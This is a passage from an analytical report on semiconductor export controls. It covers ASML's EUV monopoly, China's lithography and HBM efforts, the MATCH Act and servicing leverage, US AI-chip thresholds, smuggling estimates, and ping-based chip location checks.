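4. Before each exposure, sensors find marks left by earlier layers and map the height of the wafer's surface. The machine uses these measurements to place each layer within a nanometre or two of the one below.

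An EUV machine's mirrors must be so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its worst bump would be under a millimetre high, according to Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. They report that a machine costs $250 million and has more than 100,000 parts. ASML's newest model, which has a larger aperture, costs about $400 million. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an EUV machine is roughly the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes. ASML sold between 40 and 53 EUV machines a year from 2022 to 2024.

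### Why only one company sells it

ASML took over a lithography project from the Dutch electronics firm Philips in 1984, according to *The Fab visualizations*, an online history of chipmaking. ASML overtook its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon in the 2000s with immersion scanners, and in 2001 it bought what remained of the American optical lithography industry. EUV began as an industry consortium's project and took about thirty years to become a product. Two of ASML's biggest customers, Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, helped pay for its research. Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV during its development.

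ASML makes perhaps 15 per cent of the machine's parts itself. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) names two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, as key suppliers. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the lasers that vaporise the tin. The light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. A second seller would have to match Zeiss and Trumpf as well as ASML, or persuade the two German companies to supply it too. With so few buyers for a machine at this price, it is hard to see why a private company would try, though a government that ASML cannot supply has a much better reason to.

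### The refusal since 2019

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and ASML needed a Dutch export licence to deliver it. Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government withheld the licence in 2019 and has not allowed an EUV sale to China since.

The refusal has kept China out of the newest generations of chip, at least at commercial scale. There is currently no alternative to ASML's machines for making chips at 5 nanometres and below, which include the most advanced AI chips, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ("5 nanometres" is the name of a generation and does not measure any part of the chip.) But SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips using DUV machines. Withholding EUV has therefore made advanced chips harder for China to produce,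 but it has not stopped production.

After an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, the Dutch government later extended its controls to some DUV machines, requiring ASML to obtain licences for its more advanced immersion scanners from September 2023. A few months later, it partly revoked a licence covering two models bound for China. These controls are much looser than those on EUV machines. As of April 2026, they covered only part of the immersion range (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

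### How far China is from building its own

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, who had studied parts and reverse-engineered older machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. CNAS, a Washington think tank, cautioned in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that Beijing has often overstated its progress in chipmaking equipment. Even by Reuters' account, the machine would not be commercially viable before 2030.

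In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair. It says that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), the company claims a 1,000-watt driving laser, more than 15 watts of EUV output and over 100 hours of continuous operation, though these figures may not describe the model on display. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) adds that the source converts just over 2 per cent of the laser's power into EUV light, which is consistent with the claimed output.

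ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018. Power matters because the film on the wafer needs a fixed dose of light, and the mirrors absorb nearly all the light from the source. With a 15-watt source, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as with a 250-watt one. At Langdao's stated efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 12,500 watts. Running for 100 hours is also far short of the needs of a chip factory, which operates around the clock for months.

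ASML's early EUV machines also had weak light sources, of roughly 10 watts in about 2011, and ASML took some seven years to reach 250 watts. At that pace, Langdao would reach 250 watts in about 2033. It could go faster, because it knows which approach worked, or slower, because it cannot buy from ASML's suppliers. Langdao's own staff expect to mass-produce the source in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. China would also need the mirrors, the stages and the alignment system, and would have to make them all work together with the source.

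Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls are pointless. Ahn recalls a similar stir a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine but has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure within China for state-funded projects to show results.

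China's record with older machines supports this caution. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chiu's *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* reported in late October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers might receive a domestically built immersion scanner by the end of the year, but that the new tools were not ready for production. China was by then nearly two years late on the easier machine, and it will probably miss the EUV target too.

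Most of these estimates concern commercial production, and a government might accept a worse machine. Pakistan's first centrifuges were poor, but they enriched enough uranium for a bomb. A slow EUV machine is less useful than a slow centrifuge, though, because AI needs advanced chips in very large numbers. A machine that takes 17 times as long per exposure could supply a research programme or a few military systems, but would contribute little to the data centres that train frontier models.

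### What a smuggled machine would be worth

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied this, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. It added that a machine of this size, built in small numbers and needing constant service, could hardly be moved or run without the company's knowledge. The commerce department has published no evidence. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the claim. EUV machines travel in large cargo planes and then need lengthy installation and calibration.

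Gilli and colleagues ask what China would gain if the suspicion were true. They accept that having a machine, or parts of one, could speed up work on individual components and reveal some of ASML's design choices. But they argue that it would not convey several other things needed to build and run a competitive machine:

- the knowledge of how to make all the subsystems work together
- the understanding that ASML's engineers gained through years of trial and error
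- ASML's relationships with its suppliers
- the ability to maintain the machine

The argument depends on the machines' small margin for error. An EUV machine coordinates thousands of interdependent processes, some within tolerances smaller than an atom. A slight error in temperature, vibration or timing can ruin the output. Someone who takes a machine apart can measure a component but may not learn why the designers chose its shape, or what else must change if that shape changes. Pakistan had the same trouble with the centrifuge plans Khan stole.

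The former ASML engineers are the obvious problem for this view, because people can transfer know-how that documents and hardware cannot, as Zippe did with the centrifuge. ASML has lost secrets this way before. In 2018, according to Gore-Langton, a US court ruled that a competitor founded by former employees had stolen them.

The engineers also know much of what Gilli and colleagues say could not be learned from a machine. ASML makes only a small share of the parts, and its particular skill is making everyone's parts work together. Its former staff can bring some of that skill to a Chinese laboratory, but probably not Zeiss's ability to polish mirrors, because ASML buys the mirrors. Nobody understands a whole EUV machine in enough detail to build it, whereas one person could understand a whole centrifuge.

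The prototype Reuters described is consistent with this. Experienced people working with old parts managed to produce light, but still had to solve the optics and the integration. A smuggled machine would help such a team more than anyone else, because the team would know what to look for. Gilli and colleagues are probably right about a machine on its own, but their argument is weaker for a laboratory that already employs ASML's former engineers.

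Immersion scanners provide larger-scale evidence that possessing a machine does not quickly lead to reproducing it. Chiu counts 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking. Chinese engineers have worked beside such machines for years, but China still has no home-built equivalent in production. This evidence is imperfect because ASML still maintains the machines and can restrict what their owners see and do.

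### The way round through older machines

The closest metal wires in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation are 28 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. An immersion scanner prints lines no narrower than about 36 nanometres, with gaps of the same width, so the lines it prints in one exposure are at least about 72 nanometres apart by the same measure. Chipmakers get round this limit by building up a fine pattern from coarser ones.

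In one common method, the chipmaker prints widely spaced lines and coats their sides with a thin material. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each. Repeating the process on the walls gives four walls for every original line, which in theory reduces the spacing from 72 nanometres to 18. SemiAnalysis writes that both TSMC and SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way, and that DUV machines could also produce the 28-nanometre spacing of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips.

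This seems to contradict Gilli and colleagues, who say that nothing can replace EUV at 5 nanometres. The disagreement is mostly about economics, because SemiAnalysis is describing what the machines can physically print. Gilli and colleagues grant that repeated patterning works at 7 nanometres, but call it inefficient, hard to scale and more likely to produce defective chips. They expect it to become less competitive with each finer generation.

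Extra patterning passes raise costs because they ruin more chips and add work. Suppose a chip has ten layers with very fine patterns, and each patterning pass ruins 1 per cent of the chips. With one EUV pass per layer, about 90 per cent survive. With four DUV passes per layer, only about 67 per cent survive, and the factory does four times as much work on each of those layers. Actual loss rates vary widely between factories, but the losses compound in the same way.

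A determined government can pay for the wasted chips, but it can less easily make up for the lost capacity, since every extra pass takes machine time that could have gone to another wafer. The number of immersion scanners in China, and how well they run, therefore limits how many advanced chips it can make. This is why CNAS considers the older machines a more serious problem than the EUV prototype. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) proposes closing the gap by controlling machines according to what they can produce, applying a presumption of denial to lithography exports to anywhere in China, and restricting the servicing of immersion scanners already there.

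### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would put much of this into law. Sponsors from both parties introduced it in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the executive branch had not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

The bill would ban exports of immersion scanners to any buyer in China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Covering the whole country matters because sellers would no longer have to trust a buyer's statement about where a machine will go and what it will make. Since most of the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, the bill gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they do not, the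 US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch government, supported by several other European governments, objects to the bill's reach beyond US borders.

Congress has weakened the provisions on servicing. The March draft of the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directed American officials to seek a policy of denial from allies for servicing at the facilities it covered. An amendment on the House Rules Committee's website in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) called for only a licence requirement. Under the version negotiators had settled on by December, ASML and other companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

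As of 5 December 2026 the bill is not law, but House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. He had not publicly supported the chip measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that a final vote should come before the year-end recess, and cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent.

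ASML argues that the bill would defeat its own purpose. Stanciuc cites a warning by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. But nuclear suppliers faced the same problem, because buyers that doubted their fuel supply had a reason to produce their own. China's push to build its own scanners also predates the bill, so stricter controls would add to an existing incentive.

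### Servicing as a hold after the sale

A scanner needs its maker's support long after delivery. Parts wear out, tin from an EUV source dirties the mirror that collects the light, and settings drift beyond tolerances of a few nanometres. ASML's engineers replace the parts and recalibrate the machine, and the spares come from the few suppliers that made the originals. ASML can therefore sell an EUV machine to a Taiwanese or American chipmaker on terms much like those of a black-box transfer, with the added restriction that the buyer cannot keep the machine running for long without ASML.

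A supplier can gradually make a machine stop working by ending servicing, whereas nuclear inspectors could only expose the misuse of a plant. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says that ending servicing could make the existing machines of the Chinese AI chip designer Huawei obsolete within a few years. This estimate is uncertain because no supplier is publicly known to have tried this on that many machines. Chinese factories could keep some machines running with parts from others, and their own engineers would get better at repairs.

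*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author claims thirty years in lithography, argues by contrast that ending service would give China what it most needs to build its own scanners. It estimates that about 350 advanced scanners, worth more than $25 billion, are operating in China. If ASML had to stop servicing them, it says, Chinese toolmakers could take them apart freely and get at the data they produce as they run. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and the factories using the machines cannot see it today. *Lithography War* adds that Washington benefits from waiting, because the chips China can make with its present machines will become obsolete anyway.

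A reader cannot check the author's experience, and the argument may overstate what the data would reveal. If China would learn as little from one smuggled EUV machine as Gilli and colleagues suppose, it would not learn everything from hundreds of immersion scanners either. Still, it would learn more from the scanners than from a single smuggled machine, because they would come with years of operating data and with Chinese engineers who already know how they behave.

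Chiu draws the opposite conclusion about servicing, and argues that the support American and allied companies still provide is speeding up China's toolmakers and that existing US export rules already allow a response. The dispute is about how soon China will have its own copies of the machines. If copies are many years away, the United States and its allies lose little by continuing to service the machines, and can still threaten to stop. If copies are close, that threat will soon be worthless, so they may as well carry it out.

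The evidence on lead times favours threatening to end service rather than ending it, at least for now. China's immersion scanner is late, and no one has yet shown that it works in a factory. Service visits also let ASML see which machines are running and where, and it would lose that information if service ended. The compromise version of the bill leaves room for this approach, since a government that issues licences one at a time can refuse some and grant others, whereas a ban could be used only once.

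### Holders, lead time and inspectability

EUV technology has fewer holders than centrifuge technology ever did. Only ASML sells the machines, and it depends on suppliers that no one has yet replaced. Khan's theft led to a new seller of centrifuge technology within about fifteen years. ASML's former employees have not produced a rival seller of EUV machines, although a Chinese laboratory now has a prototype. Having so few suppliers also makes the restriction fragile, because it depends mainly on one government's licensing decisions and on keeping a few thousand specialists where they are.

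The lead time is long and uncertain. A reasonable guess is that China will print its first chips with its own EUV machine around 2030 and will need until the mid-2030s or later to do it in volume. This assumes that engineering continues at roughly its present speed, which AI could change. China already has an inferior substitute in the machines it owns, which it uses to make 7-nanometre chips. Suppliers that withhold only EUV machines can limit the quality and number of China's advanced chips for perhaps a decade. To limit them severely, suppliers would also have to restrict immersion scanners, and China already has hundreds of those.

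Finding a complete EUV machine that ASML sold should be easy compared with finding a centrifuge plant. ASML knows where it installed each one, and an owner could not easily move 180 tonnes of equipment or run it without help. Parts, or a prototype in a closed laboratory, are much easier to hide. Finding a machine also does not reveal its purpose, because the same scanner can print chips for phones and for AI. The dispute of June 2026 showed that no neutral body like the IAEA exists to check such suspicions. The US government made an accusation without publishing evidence, and ASML could offer only its own word in response.

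## Leading-edge AI chips and their memory

ASML sells a few dozen EUV machines a year. Chipmakers use them to make millions of AI chips, which companies in dozens of countries buy as ordinary equipment. The United States has tried to keep the best of these chips from China since October 2022. This is the largest attempt so far to withhold an AI component, and it has worked better than one would expect from reports of smuggling, though lithography and memory account for much of its success.

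### What makes a chip an AI chip

Training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once. Nvidia's H200, a 2024 design discussed often below, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

Fast arithmetic is of little use if a chip has to wait for data. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over links called the interconnect. An H200 can pass data to neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes a second.

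The chip also has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. To produce the next word for a single user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes. The H200's memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second, so reading takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators compensate by serving many users with each read, but memory speed still limits much of the work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is designed to ease this limit. Its makers stack eight or more memory chips, run thousands of tiny vertical wires through the stack, and place it a few millimetres from the processor.

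Nvidia designs well over half of the world's AI computing power. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest, and Huawei leads in China. Almost none of these companies owns a leading-edge factory. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the advanced AI chips designed outside China and does most of the packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes. SK Hynix had more than half of that market in 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), manufacturers have struggled to meet demand for fabrication, packaging and memory, and memory makers are diverting production from consumer electronics to AI.

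### Millions of chips against a few dozen plants

Next to the world's few enrichment plants, AI chips are a mass-market product, even at the tens of thousands of dollars apiece that Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) gives as their price. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their combined power equalled that of 2 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed but has better memory.)

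Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total available computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The second figure is higher mainly because it starts in 2022 and so includes a surge in 2023.

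With the total AI computing power ever sold growing 2.5-fold each year, about 60 per cent of it is less than a year old. A buyer shut out for a year therefore misses more than half of the computing power that exists at the end of that year. This was not true of enrichment, where old centrifuges stayed good enough.

According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the amount of hardware needed for any particular dangerous capability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve, so a government that wants to withhold that capability has to keep widening its controls. Each widening restricts more harmless buyers. Fast growth in chip sales helps suppliers stay ahead of a rival at the frontier, but it does much less to keep the rival below a fixed level of capability.

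### How the thresholds moved

The American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the Commerce Department. They rest on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

For the H200, this is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and also had an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had an interconnect of exactly 600. Nvidia cut the interconnect to 400, renamed the chip the A800 and went on selling it in China. It did much the same with the H100, which became the H800.

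A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by dropping the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of small chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

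Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, below every threshold. It was slow at arithmetic, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it rather good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and other chips with similar memory bandwidth, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

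Within three years, Nvidia had twice designed products to fall just under a threshold, each time using a property the rule did not limit. Numerical limits on commercial products often have this result. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a wider rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiers of licensing for the whole world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

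In December 2024, the United States began requiring a licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The threshold is a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of the stack, low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. The rule applies to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because the Korean factories depend on American technology. It covers only stacks sold separately. When a stack is packaged with a processor, the chip thresholds apply to the finished package.

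### What China may buy in December 2026

The present position dates largely from January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. For a buyer in mainland China, it comes to this:

- Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second or more, face a presumption of denial. This covers Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's.
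- Chips below both limits that still need a licence, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, can get one case by case.
- HBM sold separately still needs a licence.
- Chips that fall under all the older thresholds need no licence of this kind, unless the buyer is on a blacklist or the use is military.

An exporter applying for an H200 licence must certify that its sales to China will not delay supply to American customers. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half the amount of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to pass through the United States on the way to China, and the American government collects a 25 per cent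 tariff on them there.

Chinese companies can still, in principle, get a licence to buy H200s, but the trade has stopped. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters account in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia has also left such sales out of its forecast.

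Beijing had by then restricted the imports itself. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese authorities would not approve large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the United States had already let those chips go. (They are hard to square with the sales figure. At roughly $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 90,000, so most of the stockpile must date from other quarters or have come from other sellers.)

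Sales outside China have become harder. BIS guidance from May 2026, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, confirmed that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. Morrison Foerster note that the rule exempts qualifying customers headquartered in America, though their suppliers must report the transactions. The rule also restricts large data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies.

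Two bills in Congress would go further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Like the MATCH Act, both are due to be added to the annual defence bill but are not yet law. In July Beijing denounced the plan to add all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

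### How many chips leak

Nobody disputes that some restricted chips reach China, but people disagree about how many. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone can observe directly. The newest figure is much larger. SemiAnalysis says that, according to its data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays this figure without a method, a period or a margin of error.

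If each chip draws between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, then 1.5 gigawatts is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. This is a running total, so it need not contradict the estimate for 2024, but it does suggest that smuggling has grown since. The total is enormous by the standards of any other smuggled technology, but modest beside what American companies buy openly. It is about as many chips as Broadcom shipped for Google in one quarter.

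CNAS explains why diversion is hard to stop. A diverted chip usually starts with a legal sale to an approved buyer and then passes through intermediaries. Exporters check their customers against a government blacklist, but anyone can set up a new company in days, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a buyer in Malaysia had 2,400 chips in place for inspectors to see before sending them on to China. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps 6,000 chips. Together, the two cases come to about 1 per cent of the SemiAnalysis total. There have been other prosecutions, but the cases that reach court seem to be a small part of the trade.

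Still, a leaked chip does less damage than a leaked centrifuge design such as Khan's. A chip cannot be used to make more chips, and owning one does little to help build a chip factory. Diverting 1 per cent of a year's chips gives the recipient roughly 1 per cent of that year's computing power. A control on chips can therefore leak steadily and still hold back most of them. This was never true of controls on bomb material, because a small amount is enough for a weapon.

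A chip designer can also evade controls by having another company's factory make its chips. CSIS reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. An intermediary had placed the orders. The best Ascend of the time uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips, more than Huawei was making in China. The United States now presumes that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption. Only a few factories can make such chips, so checking them probably achieves more per inspector than checking thousands of chip buyers.

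### What Chinese factories can make

A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has since planned for several times as many. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites researchers who thought the January rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. That implies domestic output of less than half a million H200-class chips. Broadcom's shipments for Google in a single quarter had more than four times the computing power of that output.

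Huawei's processors are limited partly by lithography, since SMIC has to make them without EUV machines. Tang and Tran add that the H200 is generally thought to keep an advantage in software, networking large clusters and performance per watt, though the gap narrows when a Chinese developer tunes everything to Huawei's hardware.

Memory may be the tighter limit. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that China had bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 control took full effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip at the time, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Once it ran out, Huawei would depend on Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. If that was right, SMIC could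 soon make more processors than Huawei can find memory for.

CXMT is perhaps four years behind SK Hynix, which began selling HBM3 in 2022. CXMT was aiming to mass-produce it during 2026. Huawei has also announced memory it designed itself for its newer Ascend chips. But announcing a memory stack is easier than making millions of good ones, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Chinese makers also have to do this while their rivals get priority access to the best equipment.

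The United States restricted AI chips in October 2022 but did not restrict their memory until more than two years later. In between, Chinese buyers could lawfully stockpile memory, the part they were least able to make. Withholding a component works best when suppliers withhold its scarcest input at the same time.

### Checking where a chip is

The Commerce Department has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after it leaves the country. The leading proposal is to have the chip report back. A trusted server sends it a short message, a "ping", and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes puts a ceiling on the distance:

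maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the mainland. The owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look further away than it is.

This method works well for confirming that an honest owner's chip is outside China, without revealing its exact address. It is less reliable for proving that a chip is in China. A late answer could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is slow, and no answer could mean smuggling or a power cut. Tang and Tran, who draw on a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, report a precision of a few hundred miles in early demonstrations, which leaves doubt about chips near borders. They value the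 method for sorting cases, so that investigators can start with the chips that have stopped responding.

Ping-based location checks also depend on each chip's signing key staying secret. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and would need considerable strengthening. A ping also does not reveal what the chip is computing, or for whom. According to Tang and Tran, Nvidia's own location software seems to work only on Blackwell-class hardware, which leaves out older chips, including the H200s and most of those smuggled so far.

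The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would accept facility inspections, company attestations or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have thought tracking was feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, but the company's later conduct fits his account. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out computing power, to use a tool that verifies who is using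 its chips and where, according to Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Faisal describes this as tracking that US government auditors could use, and says it applies to neoclouds outside the United States.

Nvidia made a better objection in 2025, when it argued that a built-in back door or "kill switch" would give hackers a way into every customer's systems. This is a serious point against mechanisms that can disable a chip. CNAS describes one, called offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops once it has used up the work its licence allows. That would give suppliers leverage over buyers after the sale, as servicing does for ASML, but the same power to disable chips would make the mechanism an attractive target for hackers. A chip that only answers pings carries much less of this risk.

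Monitoring requirements could also hurt chip sales in China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 contained tracking features, and every new requirement gives Beijing another reason to steer companies towards Huawei. But location checks are meant for chips bound for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where Beijing's distrust matters very little.

### Whether denial hastens substitution

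Huang has argued for years that refusing to sell to China is a mistake. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that conceding the market "is a disservice to our country". In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) makes the case to investors that the controls may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers a protected home market, which subsidies never could. That market brings revenue for research and gives programmers a reason to leave Nvidia's familiar software, which has kept customers loyal for more than a decade.

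The mechanism is real but slow, because Chinese chipmakers already have enough customers. Companies in China queued for H200s and pay extra for smuggled chips, which shows that demand there exceeds supply. Huawei can probably sell every good chip it makes. Its output this year and next depends on SMIC's scanners and on HBM, so refusing to export more Nvidia chips adds little to it. The effect on software and investment will come later and is harder to estimate.

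The licensing of H200s in 2026 was also a rough test of the opposite policy. If denying China chips pushes it to make its own, relaxing the denial should have weakened that push. Instead, Beijing held up the imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that it tied some approvals to purchases of domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and they conclude that the sales did not seem to be changing China's push for its own supply. A defender of Huang's view could reply that the licensing came four years too late, because Beijing had already learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the United States cannot now restore China's dependence by selling it more chips. The remaining question is how much computing power China gets while it builds up its own industry.

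The evidence suggests that export controls have reduced China's share of AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China, so China's share has perhaps halved. It would have shrunk somewhat even under free trade, because American technology companies have been spending so heavily; five of them invested more than $400 billion in 2025. But Chinese companies were plainly willing to buy far more chips than they could get.

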